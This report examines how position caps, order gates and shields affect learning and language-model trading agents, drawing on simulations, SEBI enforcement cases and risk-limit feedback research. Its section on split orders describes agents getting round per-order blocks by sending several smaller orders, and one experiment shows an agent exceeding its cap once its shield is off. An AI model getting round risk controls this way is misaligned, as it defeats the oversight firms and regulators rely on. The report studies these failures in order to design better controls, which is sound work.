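A more serious weakness is that both the shielded and unshielded agents lost reward in training whenever they proposed an order outside the limits. The experiment therefore measures how much a shield reduces the performance of an agent that has already learned to avoid most violations. Measuring the effect of the rules themselves would require a comparison with an agent trained without the penalties or the shield. The experiment also didn't test an agent trained without the shield and then blocked by it, as happens when a firm adds a limit to an existing agent.

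One of the shield's three rules, a ban on self-trades, was never tested because the agent only sold and so could not trade with itself. Borjigin and He also propose cryptographic proofs that would let a regulator confirm, without seeing an agent's trades, that it stayed within its limits. They did not generate any proofs. They checked the trading logs and passed them to a mock verifier, so their estimate that a proof would take between seconds and a minute is untested.

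### When the market gets harder

Two stress tests changed the market. One raised the one-way message delay from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds, and the other removed half of the market makers and random traders.

| Average shortfall (basis points) | Shielded agent | Unshielded agent | Volume schedule | Even schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal market | 2.15 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 2.80 |
| Slow messages | 2.55 | about 2.55 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
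| Thin market | 3.1 | 3.0 | not given | 3.5 |

Borjigin and He write that the shielded agent still clearly outperformed the fixed schedules when messages were slow, but in their figures it did worse than the volume schedule. In the thin market, the shield again cost about 0.1 basis points, while the unshielded agent often took 15 to 20 per cent of the volume and had some very poor days.

Even the thin market had enough volume for the agent to finish its order, and Borjigin and He acknowledge that they did not test a market with too little. Under a 10 per cent cap, the agent can sell 100,000 shares only if at least a million trade during the day. If only 800,000 trade, at least 20,000 shares remain unsold, however well the agent has learned. The cost of the cap then depends mainly on the overnight price change, and an average shortfall over ordinary days does not include that cost.

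Borjigin and He also switched off the shield partway through some runs. In one, trading on an exchange suddenly increased, and the agent sold about 20 per cent of that minute's volume at slightly better prices. In another run with the same surge but the shield on, the agent stayed within 10 per cent. The penalties during training had therefore not taught the agent to keep to the limit without the shield. Borjigin and He present this as an example and give no averages, so it is unclear how much the agent gained overall.

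### How the cost depends on the level of the cap

The same experiment also varied the cap:

| Cap (share of market volume) | Average shortfall (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 2.15 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.85 |

On a $10 million order, tightening the cap from 10 to 5 per cent costs $1,350, while loosening it from 10 to 50 per cent saves only $300. The finding that compliance is almost free therefore holds at a 10 per cent cap but would not hold at 5 per cent. A firm that has to defend the level of a limit needs a curve like this one, because a single comparison cannot show how close the limit is to the range where further tightening raises costs sharply.

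The sweep also casts doubt on the original comparison. With a 50 per cent cap, the agent's shortfall was 1.85 basis points, lower than the unshielded agent's 2.05, although an agent with no cap should do at least as well as one with a very loose cap. The penalties may still have kept the unshielded agent close to the 10 per cent limit. In that case, 1.85 is the better baseline, and the 10 per cent cap costs 0.30 basis points instead of 0.10. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the result. The paper does not report whether a new agent was trained for each cap.

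### Language models behind TradeGauntlet's gates

Nandi and colleagues measured the cost of limits on language models. Their per-order gate rejects a limit order if it is larger than twice normal depth, would occupy a third price level on the same side, or would trade against the account's own waiting orders. Their aggregate gate makes the same checks and caps the total live quantity on each side, usually at twice normal depth.

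In each 12-minute session, the model had to either buy 40 lots cheaply or make a market while holding at most 30 lots long or short. Once a minute, it received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, so it could adapt to the gate during the session, although nobody had trained it to. Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240.

On the buying task, neither model broke a conduct rule in any session. Sonnet bought nearly all of its 40 lots. Haiku bought only about 60 per cent, and the aggregate gate lowered that share by 5 percentage points.

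On the market-making task, the gate removed Sonnet's self-trades, which had occurred in 10 of 30 sessions, but it also reduced trading. The table counts two-sided fills, meaning the smaller of the lots bought and the lots sold:

| Model and instructions | No gate | Aggregate gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with a reminder about conduct | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 13.3 | 14.0 |
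| Haiku, with a reminder about conduct | 10.9 | 10.5 |

Across both sets of instructions, the gate reduced Sonnet's result by 3.2 lots a session, or about 15 per cent. The loss was about 21 per cent without the reminder and 8 per cent with it. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 would have occupied a third price level, 16 would have been self-trades and 9 exceeded the aggregate cap. The restriction on price levels is therefore the most likely source of the loss. Sonnet tended to quote at several prices, which is unrelated to self-trading, so a firm that wanted only to prevent self-trades could probably have done so with a much smaller loss.

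Some of the 15 per cent may not be a real loss, because a self-trade counts as both a purchase and a sale, and the definition of two-sided fills does not exclude it. The results for the language models also leave out profit, so the trades Sonnet lost may have been profitable or unprofitable.

Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the gate, a hard limit, did not reduce its fills. The reminder, a sentence in the instructions, reduced them by 2.8 lots a session without a detectable reduction in self-trades. The reminder also seems to have caused more replies that the program could not read. Haiku gave at least one in 45 of 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with 4 of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues dropped the sessions with such replies from the comparison, which may have biased it.

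### Fixed programs under two caps

Nandi and colleagues also tested simple trading programs that cannot adapt to a limit. Two of them bought a parent order of 80 lots in pieces, and the others made markets. Normal depth was 10 lots, so the two caps allowed 20 and 10 live lots on each side. The table gives the average change from trading without a gate, on the same 100 simulated paths:

| Program | Measure | Cap of 20 | Cap of 20 and throttle | Cap of 10 |
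|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled buyer | Share of order filled | No change | No change | −20 points |
| Buyer in 10-lot slices | Share of order filled | No change | No change | −8 points |
| Large market maker | Lots traded | +1.7 | −5.7 | −60.2 |
| Large market maker | Profit (tick-lots) | +0.6* | −2.5* | −27.0 |
| Patient market maker | Lots traded | −23.3 | −23.3 | −74.5 |
| Patient market maker | Profit (tick-lots) | +1.4* | +1.4* | +0.2* |

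*Not distinguishable from zero.

A cap of 20 lots hardly affected the two buyers, while a cap of 10 kept them from completing much of their orders. The 20-lot cap reduced volume most for the patient market maker, which lost 31 per cent of its trades and held 8.9 fewer lots of inventory on average. The lost trades were worth little because its profit without any gate was already about zero, but the profit estimate is imprecise, and a loss of up to 7 tick-lots is still possible.

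The large market maker almost stopped trading under the tighter cap because it quoted 12 lots at a time, and the gate rejected the entire order when it exceeded 10. It might have kept most of its trading if the gate had cut the order to 10 lots, or if the agent could have learned to quote 10. The result is a fair estimate of what happens when a firm imposes the cap on an old program without changing anything else, but it probably overstates the effect on a learning agent.

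The throttle reduced trading more than any other part of the looser control. It rejected new orders once an account had sent at least 20 orders in the past half-hour and its cancellations exceeded 90 per cent of that number. In a separate test on 40 paths, the large market maker traded 59.5 lots without a gate, 50.9 with the full gate and 59.1 with only the throttle off. The throttle therefore accounted for about 95 per cent of the lost volume. In a related test of the same program, however, the size cap rejected 20 orders per session and the throttle only 7, so a firm that relied on rejection counts would have loosened the size cap, which was the wrong limit. For the same reason, Sonnet's 63 rejections suggest the source of its lost fills but do not prove it.

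The length of the test mattered just as much:

| Large market maker's lots traded | 12-minute session | One-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 60.5 | 300.6 |
| Aggregate gate with throttle | 51.8 | 74.4 |
| Per-order gate with throttle | 26.4 | 51.2 |

The aggregate gate appeared to cost 14 per cent in the short session and 75 per cent in the long one. The short session often ended soon after the throttle started, but the long one lasted an hour, so the program could be blocked, resume and be blocked again. A test of any limit that counts events over a window has to last several times as long as the window.

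The last row is surprising because the per-order gate cost more than the aggregate gate despite having one fewer restriction. It accepted more orders, so the program reached the throttle's minimum of 20 sooner. Because limits interact, a firm that measures the cost of each one separately and adds up the results can get the total badly wrong.

### Why zero alerts may mean nothing

A firm that installs a limit will probably also check whether its surveillance system raises fewer alerts. Nandi and colleagues prove that in some cases it is certain whether it will before anyone trades.

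Their aggregate gate rejects an order if the account's live quantity on that side would exceed m times normal depth. Their detector looks for a group of orders that adds up to at least k times normal depth when the account trades on the other side. For this comparison, it uses the highest normal depth at which any order in the group was submitted. If m is smaller than k, the detector can never raise an alert on orders that the gate has admitted:

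1. When the gate admitted the last order in the group, the account's live quantity on that side, including the new order, was at most m times normal depth at that moment.
2. That depth was no higher than the highest in the group, so the quantity was at most m times the highest depth.
3. Orders can only shrink after that, as they trade or as the account cancels them. When the account trades on the other side, the group is therefore still at most m times the highest depth, which is less than k times.

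With a normal depth of 10 lots, m = 2 and k = 3, the gate never lets the account display more than 20 lots, but the detector needs 30 to raise an alert. It therefore reports zero alerts, just as it would if a bug had disabled it completely. The same applies to self-trades when a gate blocks them, and to the 180-second lock on large displays described earlier.

If the detector used current depth instead of normal depth, the gate could fail to prevent an alert, because it checks only new orders. An account could display 20 lots when normal depth was 10. If depth then fell to 6, those orders would be 3.3 times current depth and could trigger the alert.

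A fall in alerts can also be misleading when the alerts were false. Nandi and colleagues wrote one program as an honest market maker that renewed its quotes every three minutes. It triggered conduct alerts in 34 of 40 sessions without a gate and in none with the gate, which also reduced its volume by 20 per cent. Someone who looked only at alerts might credit the gate with preventing misconduct in 34 sessions, when it had only reduced honest trading. To judge a detector, a firm has to run it on orders that have not passed through the gate, including known misconduct and honest trading that resembles it.

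### Inventory limits on learning market makers

A market maker's position limit should be easier to study than a limit on displayed orders, because the benefit (smaller losses when the price moves) is visible in the market maker's own accounts. But most experiments with learning market makers keep the limit fixed and vary something else.

An influential early example is *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* by Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018). They replayed eight months of order data from 2010 for ten European stocks. Their agent quoted 1,000 shares on each side and could hold at most 10,000 shares, long or short. At the limit, it could place only orders that reduced its position. Every learning agent had this limit, so the experiment cannot be used to measure what the limit cost.

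They varied the reward. An agent that earned its plain trading profit tended to build up large positions and bet on the price. The alternative was

reward = profit − max(0, η × holding × price change)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose η is 0.6 and the agent holds 1,000 shares. If the price rises by 2 cents, the agent makes $20 on its holding but receives a reward of only $8. If the price falls by 2 cents, it bears the full loss of $20. It therefore has less reason to hold shares in the hope of a rise.

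Compared with the basic agent, this reward lowered the day-to-day standard deviation of profit for all ten stocks. Average profit rose for five and fell for five. The final version of the agent, which also had a better description of the market, held an average of 104 HSBC shares, about 1 per cent of its limit, so the limit probably hardly ever affected it. Such a limit costs almost nothing in normal trading and still protects the firm if the agent malfunctions, although a tighter limit would protect the firm better.

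*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) still uses the reward of Spooner and colleagues for its baseline agent. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better control of holdings with a direct inventory penalty than with either that reward or plain profit. It notes as a weakness that the penalty stays the same when the market becomes more volatile.

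Cheridito and Weiss cap the number of lots their agent can place at each decision at either 2 or 20. This does not limit the agent's position, because an agent that can place 2 lots at each of the 20 decisions in a session could accumulate 40. They also penalise inventory during training, and find that this makes profits steadier but lower on average.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a hard position limit. A developer could do so by training, say, ten agents with no limit and ten at each of several limits, then testing them all on the same days with the same rule for closing positions. Recording how often each agent reaches its limit would also help. If the agents with a 40-lot limit never reach it, for example, the limit has no effect on their performance, and any difference between them and the unlimited agents is due to chance.

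### When a limit improves the results

A limit cannot improve the expected reward of an agent that already maximises it perfectly, because the agent could already decline to use the options the limit removes. The exception is when other traders behave differently because of the limit. Otherwise, if a limit improves results, the agent had not learned the best policy, the test market differed from the training market, or the firm measured something that the reward left out. The steadier results of Borjigin and He's shielded agent may be an example of the last case, because its reward was based on average cost and did not penalise variation.

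A simple program that does not optimise anything can benefit more directly. Cheridito and Weiss tested one that always quoted at the best bid and ask. They compared the price of each trade with the midpoint 30 seconds later, which shows whether the market moved against the program after the trade:

| Average gain per lot after 30 seconds (ticks) | One lot on each side | Ten lots on each side |
|---|---|---|
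| Only random traders | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Also traders who follow imbalances in the order book | 0.23 | −0.06 |

A size cap would have lowered the gain per lot in the first market but turned a small average loss per lot into a gain in the second, because larger quotes there were more exposed to price moves that other traders caused. An improvement in one simulator is therefore weak evidence that a limit will help elsewhere. Nandi and colleagues found something similar with their patient market maker. The 20-lot cap raised its profit by 7.2 tick-lots when quotes jumped in response to large imbalances, but had no detectable effect when quotes responded as the researchers had estimated from Microsoft's order book.

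Studies that change several things at once are harder still to interpret. *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes an agent that uses a language model's reading of financial news. The paper adds a filter for unreliable signals, a penalty for dangerous exposure and a hard rule that forces the agent to sell. Together, these reduced the largest peak-to-trough loss from 58.4 to 56.1 per cent and increased returns. The hard rule may have produced all of the improvement or none of it, or it may have made the results worse while the other two changes more than compensated. To find out, the developer would have to test all eight combinations of the three changes on the same data.

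## Orders split to stay under a limit

A limit of 20 lots per order rejects one order for 60 lots but admits six orders for 10 lots each. A limit of 10 lots still admits all six, and under a limit of 5 the agent can trade the same 60 lots in twelve orders. A developer can prevent this only by limiting the combined size of related orders, and then has to decide which orders count as related.

### Splitting without an intention to evade

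Suppose an agent expects a price to rise and earns 1 tick on each lot it buys now. The gateway rejects any order above 20 lots, so an order for 60 earns nothing. An order for 20 earns 20 tick-lots, and if the price has not moved yet, the agent can order another 20. With a discount γ of 0.99, three such orders are worth

20 + 0.99 × 20 + 0.99² × 20 = 59.4

The agent learns to send all three orders because each is profitable. It can learn this without any information about the limit, and if a mask has always removed larger orders, it has never sent one. If the gateway instead allowed 20 lots in total over ten minutes, it would reject the second and third orders, and the sequence would be worth only 20.

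An agent can also split a position across accounts, exchanges or products. If a position limit of 30 lots applies to one futures contract, and a second contract follows the same price, an agent that buys 30 lots of each earns twice as much from a price rise as it would with one contract. Training favours any behaviour that earns reward and doesn't count towards the limit.

A language model can split an order to stay under a limit without any training on that limit. If a customer asks it to buy 60 lots and the gateway rejects the order as larger than 20, sending three orders for 20 is a reasonable response, because the limit could apply to each order rather than to the total. The developer can remove this ambiguity by including the remaining total in the rejection message.

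### Ordinary slicing

Traders also split large orders for a legitimate reason. A single order for 50,000 shares could push the price far against the buyer. iason's *Algorithmic Trading* (2026) describes how an execution algorithm takes a parent order and constraints such as a deadline, a price limit and a maximum share of volume, then sets the size, timing and venue of each smaller order. ESMA counts slicing as algorithmic trading when a firm automates it, and does not treat slicing as suspicious in itself.

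Legitimate order splitting and evasion of a limit can produce identical child orders. The difference is whether someone with authority approved the total. Six orders for 10 lots carry out a portfolio manager's decision if the manager has approved a purchase of 60, but the same orders get around a block if the firm's risk system has just rejected an order for 60.

A developer can find out whether a limit is causing the splitting by training the agent under several limits in a simulator. The results might look like this:

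| Limit per order | Agent A's average order | Agent B's average order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lots | 12 | 20 |
| 40 lots | 12 | 40 |
| 100 lots | 12 | 60 |

Agent A splits its orders for reasons unrelated to the limit, but Agent B would send 60 lots at once if the limit allowed it. The firm now knows that its limit changes only the size of Agent B's orders, though this doesn't mean Agent B is doing anything wrong.

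Under ESMA's guidance, traders must not override a hard block or get round it by splitting the blocked order. Citigroup's staff did something similar in 2018, when they split a purchase that had exceeded an exchange's limit on single orders. The guidance concerns traders, but a firm could hardly defend an agent that split blocked orders in the same way.

To apply this to an agent, the program has to keep a record of the orders it rejects. After rejecting an order for 60 lots, for instance, it could allow no more than 20 lots in total on the same side for the next ten minutes, unless risk staff review the block and lift it. This will sometimes delay an agent that made one mistake and then corrected it.

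### Limits on parent orders and running totals

Besides the limits on parent and child orders, ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of an automated strategy's child orders with the parent order's original quantity. National supervisors can use this non-binding guidance when they inspect firms.

The three checks catch different faults. In this example, the limit is 1,000 shares for a child order and 50,000 for a parent order, and someone wants to buy 5,000 shares in pieces of 500:

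| Fault | Child limit | Parent limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone types 500,000 instead of 5,000 | Admits every piece | Blocks the order | Admits every piece |
| A loop keeps sending pieces of 500 | Admits every piece | Admits the order | Blocks the eleventh piece |
| The program sends all 5,000 as one piece | Blocks the piece | Admits the order | Admits the piece |

The running total does not catch the typing error because the pieces add up to the mistyped number. ESMA asked for the running total to catch faults like the loop, which also occurred at Knight Capital.

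A learning agent may not have a parent order. A market maker, for example, decides how much to trade as it goes along. An agent that can create its own parent orders could also create six for 10 lots each, which would bring back the original problem. The parent order and its identifier should therefore come from outside the agent. Where no parent exists, the program can use a rolling total:

bought in the past ten minutes + live buys + new buy ≤ 60 lots

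The window has to roll, because if the count restarts at 10:10, the agent can buy 60 lots just before and 60 more just after. The program should count purchases and sales separately, because an agent that buys 60 lots and sells 60 ends with no position but has traded 120 lots.

Slicing logic is also on ESMA's list of changes that may call for a new test. Retraining a learning agent can change how it slices orders without anyone editing that part of the program, so the developer should compare order sizes and running totals before and after retraining.

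### What to add up

The firm can add up orders at five levels:

| Orders added up across | Gap it closes | Data needed | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent order | Child orders exceed the approved total | An identifier linking each child to its parent, plus fills and live orders | The firm or broker that splits the order |
| One account | The agent uses several parent orders or none | All the account's orders, fills and holdings | The account's broker |
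| Accounts under common control | Trading continues in a second account | Ownership records and every account's orders | The group that owns the accounts, and regulators in part |
| Several exchanges | The agent uses the full limit at each exchange | Orders from every exchange, with synchronised clocks | The firm, and its broker for orders sent through that broker |
| Related instruments | The agent builds one exposure from shares, futures and options | Contract sizes, prices, option sensitivities and index weights | The firm's risk system, and regulators in part |

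The form of the limit affects which orders have to be added together. A fixed limit of 20,000 shares at each of three exchanges allows 60,000 in total. A limit of 10 per cent of each exchange's volume allows 10 per cent of the combined volume, so the program does not have to share data between exchanges. It still has to add up orders across accounts, because two accounts that each trade 10 per cent of the volume trade 20 per cent together.

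Even within one account, a cap on the total does not remove all the benefit of splitting orders. In their tests, Nandi and colleagues found schedules of split orders that raised no rule-based alert, and aggregate caps removed only part of the gain from those schedules.

For accounts under common control, the program also needs a record of which agent sent each order. ESMA notes that supervisors struggle to link conduct to a strategy when a firm runs several algorithms at once. If every order carries identifiers for its agent, parent order and ultimate owner, the firm can add up orders by any of the three.

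### Converting three instruments into one exposure

The program adds up shares, futures and options by converting each into the number of shares that would gain or lose the same amount from a small change in the share price. For options, it uses delta, the change in the option's price when the share price rises by one unit. Delta is between 0 and 1 for a call (the right to buy) and between −1 and 0 for a put (the right to sell).

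Suppose a share costs $100, and the firm limits an agent's exposure to the equivalent of 10,000 shares. The agent holds these positions, with each futures or options contract covering 100 shares:

| Position | Calculation | Share equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 shares | 4,000 × 1 | 4,000 |
| 30 futures contracts | 30 × 100 × 1 | 3,000 |
| 80 call contracts with a delta of 0.5 | 80 × 100 × 0.5 | 4,000 |
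| Total | | 11,000 |

Each position is less than half the limit, but the total exceeds it by 1,000. The total depends heavily on how the options are counted. If the calls cost $2 a share, the agent paid $16,000 for them, the price of 160 shares, so counting them at cost would give a total of 7,160, well within the limit. Counting every share the options cover would give 15,000, which overstates the exposure.

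The gap between cost and exposure is widest just before options expire. India's regulator SEBI gives an example in an interim order reproduced in NSE's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). If a share trades at 100 rupees, calls on two shares with one day left may cost only about 1 rupee in total and carry the same exposure as owning one share. A limit on spending would therefore allow about a hundred times as much exposure through these options as through shares.

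Delta also gives the correct total for combinations of options. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike price has the same payoff as a forward contract, an agreement to buy the share later at that price. If the call's delta is 0.55, the put's is −0.45, and selling the put adds 0.45, for a total of 1.

However, delta changes with the share price. If the agent holds 60 call contracts instead of 80, its total is exactly 10,000. If the share price then rises to $103, the delta might increase to 0.7, which would take the total to 11,200 without a new order. The program can allow for this by calculating the exposure at several prices, for example 5 per cent above and below the current one, and applying the limit to the largest result.

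Live orders should be counted as cautiously as in the worst-case position, so a live order to sell futures does not make room for more calls.

### The Jane Street case

SEBI has used these methods in several enforcement cases. The largest concerns the US trading firm Jane Street and Bank Nifty, an Indian bank index. SEBI's allegations are preliminary, and Jane Street disputes them. SEBI's order shows what a regulator can find by combining records that would fall under separate limits, although the case doesn't concern a learning agent.

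According to SEBI, four Jane Street companies bought 43.7 billion rupees of shares and stock futures in the index's banks on the morning of 17 January 2024, supporting the index. Meanwhile, they built options positions, equivalent to 321 billion rupees of the index, that would gain if the index fell. They then sold almost all the shares and futures. SEBI alleges that this pushed the index down, so that their profit on the options exceeded their losses on the shares and futures.

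SEBI treated the four companies as one group. Its evidence included financial statements that named a common parent, a US broker's regulatory filing, a joint reply to SEBI's questions and the email domain in the companies' account applications. The grouping mattered because the trading was spread across companies. From January 2023 to March 2025, one Indian company took nearly all the group's losses in shares, while a Singapore company took about 90 per cent of the group's losses in stock futures. SCC Online's *SEBI restrains JS Group from accessing securities market; prohibits buying/selling/dealing in Securities* also describes an Indian company trading shares during the day and two foreign investors holding large positions in futures and options.

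SEBI combined the group's trades in shares, futures and options and examined selected days minute by minute. It chose most of them from the group's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, but stressed that it used profit only to select days, not as evidence of wrongdoing. The 18 days it analysed in depth are therefore not representative of the group's trading.

The group's options position was equivalent to a large sale of the index, so buying shares brought its net exposure closer to zero. A program that limits net exposure but always admits orders that reduce it would have let the purchases through. A cap on the group's share of trading volume would have been more useful. SEBI found that the group accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of all trading in every bank share it bought except HDFC Bank, so a 10 per cent cap across its accounts would have restricted most of the purchases.

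The firm could also compare the sizes of opposite positions. A trader who buys shares and sells equivalent options to profit from a price difference normally holds similar amounts of each. Here, the options exposure was 7.3 times the size of the purchases. That ratio is a reason to ask questions, but it is not conclusive, because a firm can have other positions or reasons for trading.

Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports Jane Street's defence that the trades were index arbitrage. In *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, Kochuveedan (2026) writes that the firm also told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that earlier surveillance reports had found no manipulation. If they did find none, examiners reached different conclusions about the firm's trading.

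As part of the dispute, Jane Street wants order logs with counterparties, times, prices and quantities. SEBI says it has already supplied everything it relied on, and that it removed the counterparties' names because it does not allege collusion with them. Tiwari (2026), in *Jane Street appeal*, reports that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on this request. In July 2025, SEBI had barred the group from trading in India, but it lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited the alleged gains of about 48.4 billion rupees.

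### Trading that moves to another account or product

A second Indian case shows why a limit should apply to the owner as well as the account. In September 2026, SEBI barred six parties, including the broker Prrsaar Sampada and a related company, in an interim order made without hearing them first. It alleges that they moved the prices of futures on smaller companies' shares to profit from options on the same shares. After India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) questioned the broker in February and March, the trading allegedly stopped in the broker's account and continued in the related company's (Tiwari, 2026, *Sebi bars broker and related entity for cross-segment price manipulation*).

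If a limit applied only to the broker's account, the related company's count would start at zero. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that the investigation began because the broker was making unusually large profits in options while losing money in futures on the same shares. A program that tracked only the futures would have recorded a series of losing trades.

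In another case, SEBI examined orders in the closing auction that Indian exchanges introduced on 3 August 2026. According to the preliminary findings described in Outlook Business' *Sebi bans Copthall Mauritius, Mansi Broking from markets over alleged manipulation*, one broker placed orders to sell 1.265 million shares in eight companies in the Sensex index below the reference price, then cancelled them all within seconds. The broker also held put options that could gain if the index fell.

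A limit on each share would have treated these as eight unrelated orders. The lock on large displayed orders would not have stopped the cancellations either, because it starts only when an order fills on the other side of the same book. To cover this case, a shield would also need the agent's options positions and the weight of each share in the index. It could then block large auction orders that would benefit an options position expiring the same day. But it would also block some genuine hedges, so a firm would need a way to approve those in advance.

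### India's combined position limits

SEBI has also changed how it measures positions. Its *Consultation Paper on Enhancing Trading Convenience and Strengthening Risk Monitoring in Equity Derivatives* (2025) explains that the old method added futures and options at notional value, the full value of the shares or index they cover. The new method uses delta to convert options into equivalent futures.

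For index options, each entity's intraday net position is now limited to 50 billion rupees, according to Structured Retail Products' *Indian regulator tightens rules on intraday position limits in index options*. *Framework for Intraday Position Limits Monitoring for Equity Index Derivatives* (2025), a summary of the rules, also lists a gross limit of 100 billion rupees, which counts long and short positions without offsetting them. Jane Street's options position on the morning of 17 January 2024 was more than six times today's net limit. But if an exchange applied the limit to each company separately, four companies could together hold a net position of 200 billion rupees.

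Some older limits treated products separately. In a circular on brokers' positions, SEBI describes a limit for each index of 75 billion rupees or 15 per cent of all open positions, whichever is higher. The limit applied separately to futures and options, so a broker could use it twice. SEBI was responding to requests to measure these positions by delta, as is done for clients' positions.

### Delays in the total

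A group limit has to use up-to-date figures from every place where its agents trade. Suppose the limit is 60 lots, the group has used 45, and three gateways each keep a copy of the total. If each accepts an order for 15 lots before the copies update, the group reaches 90 lots.

The firm can avoid this by sending every order through one counter, but that adds delay and creates a single point of failure. It can also give each gateway a quota of 5 lots. The group then cannot exceed 60, but a gateway will reject an order for 10 lots even though the group has room for 15. The firm can reduce this problem by moving unused quota between gateways, as long as it takes the quota from one gateway before giving it to another.

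Exchanges often check combined positions much less frequently. For derivatives on single stocks, NSE takes four random snapshots a day to measure how much of the market-wide limit traders have used. The rules for index options require at least four snapshots of each entity's position, including one between 14:45 and 15:30. If the other three fall at random in the 330 minutes before 14:45, the chance that at least one catches a 30-minute breach in that period is

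1 − (300/330)³ = 25%

Such snapshots can discourage large positions and provide evidence for a penalty, but they cannot block an order. A firm that wants a hard limit on combined exposure has to calculate that exposure before each order.

### Accounts linked by mistake

Linking accounts by shared details becomes unreliable when there are many accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. If a matching program wrongly links one pair in a million, it creates about 50 false links. If only 30 pairs really belong together, most of the program's links are wrong even if it finds all 30.

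Linking two accounts by mistake can stop an honest agent because a stranger has used up the shared limit, while missing a real link lets one owner use two limits. The firm should therefore combine accounts automatically only when it has strong evidence, such as ownership documents, and send weaker matches to a person. SEBI's list of evidence in the Jane Street case is a reasonable model, because a shared email domain alone could belong to an outside service provider. Similar trading is even weaker evidence, since two customers may be using the same agent.

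Combining accounts can also reveal information. If two desks at a bank share a limit but are not allowed to know each other's positions, one desk can infer from an unexpected rejection that the other has been trading. The bank can give each desk a fixed quota to prevent this, but that leaves some of the limit unused.

### Exposure that no single firm can measure

A trading firm can add up its own positions if all its agents report to one risk system. A broker has no record of the positions a customer holds elsewhere. The customer could supply the data, but the broker would have to trust that data.

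Regulators can combine more records, as SEBI did for shares, futures and options in India, but a position in another country or a private contract between two firms may still be missing. They also usually combine the records after the trades have taken place. A broker therefore cannot treat its own aggregate limit as a cap on the customer's whole position. It can set the limit low enough that the orders it handles are unlikely to disrupt the market by themselves, and require customers who need a higher limit to disclose the positions they hold elsewhere.

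## When many agents hit the same limits

A firm usually sets its limits assuming that other traders will carry on as normal when a limit stops its agent. This assumption fails when many firms' agents reach similar limits at the same time. The traders who would have bought from the agent have then stopped buying or are selling too, and limits that protect each firm on its own can make a fall in prices worse for all of them.

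### Blocking orders and forcing sales

Suppose 25 market-making agents each bid for 10 lots at the best price, so the order book displays 250 lots. Twenty of them follow the same rule, which is to withdraw their quotes and send no new ones if the price moves 2 per cent in a minute. If the price falls that much, only 50 lots remain. A sale of 100 lots, which the bids at the best price could have absorbed a minute earlier, now pushes the price down further.

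This rule removes buyers but adds no sellers. Suppose each of the twenty agents also holds 30 lots and has to halve its position after the same fall. Together they must sell 300 lots into a book with bids for 50.

| Shared limit | Type | Effect in a sudden fall |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | Blocks orders | Market makers that have bought up to the limit stop bidding |
| Message throttle | Blocks orders | Agents that have updated their quotes often cannot post new bids |
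| Price collar | Blocks orders | Agents cannot sell far below the reference price, or even at the market price if the reference lags |
| Value-at-risk limit | Forces sales | Agents must sell when volatility rises |
| Stop-loss | Forces sales | Agents must sell when the price falls |

Of these, only the collar holds back sellers, and it may just delay them. The usual exemption for orders that reduce a position also favours selling when prices fall, because an agent that has bought up to its limit can still sell but cannot buy more.

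### Twenty agents with the same value-at-risk limit

Value at risk estimates how much a position could lose on a bad day. At the 99 per cent level, losses should exceed it on only one day in a hundred. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero,

value at risk = 2.33 × daily volatility × position

Suppose 20 agents each have a one-day 99 per cent value-at-risk limit of $10 million and hold as much as it allows. At a daily volatility of 1 per cent, each may hold 10/(2.33 × 0.01), or about $429 million. If volatility doubles to 2 per cent, each may hold only about $215 million, so together they must sell about $4.3 billion.

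Those sales move the price and raise volatility again. Assume, purely for illustration, that each $1 billion of sales adds 0.1 percentage points to daily volatility:

| Round | Daily volatility | Each agent may hold | Each agent sells | All 20 sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | $429 million | – | – |
| 1 | 2.00% | $215 million | $215 million | $4.29 billion |
| 2 | 2.43% | $177 million | $38 million | $0.76 billion |
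| 3 | 2.51% | $171 million | $5 million | $0.11 billion |

Volatility settles at 2.52 per cent, after total sales of about $5.2 billion. The agents' own selling accounts for a fifth of that volatility.

A single agent with the same limit would first sell $215 million, which would raise volatility by 0.02 percentage points and force it to sell only another $2 million. A firm that tests the limit on its own agent will therefore find almost no feedback.

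The result depends heavily on how much sales raise volatility. If each $1 billion of sales adds 0.5 percentage points, volatility ends at 5.5 per cent and the agents sell $7.0 billion of their original $8.6 billion. The example leaves out the fall in the price, which reduces the value of the positions and so the sales required, and any investors who buy at the lower price. On the other hand, a firm that has just lost money may cut the $10 million limit, which would require more sales.

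### Research on risk limits and feedback

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010) call this kind of risk endogenous in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*. Traders act on the risk they perceive, and their actions create some of the risk they then observe. In equilibrium, perceived and actual risk are equal, as when volatility in the example settles at 2.52 per cent.

The same three economists had simulated the effect nine years earlier in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001), which compared model economies with and without value-at-risk limits on traders. With the limits, prices were lower and more volatile, and slumps were deeper and lasted longer. The differences were sometimes considerable.

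Limits of this kind can also link unrelated assets. An agent that breaches its limit because of one stock can get back within it by selling another. In *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk*, Zigrand, Shin and Danielsson (2010) solve a model in which such sales make returns correlated even though the underlying shocks are independent. Diversification would therefore protect a firm least when many others have the same limit.

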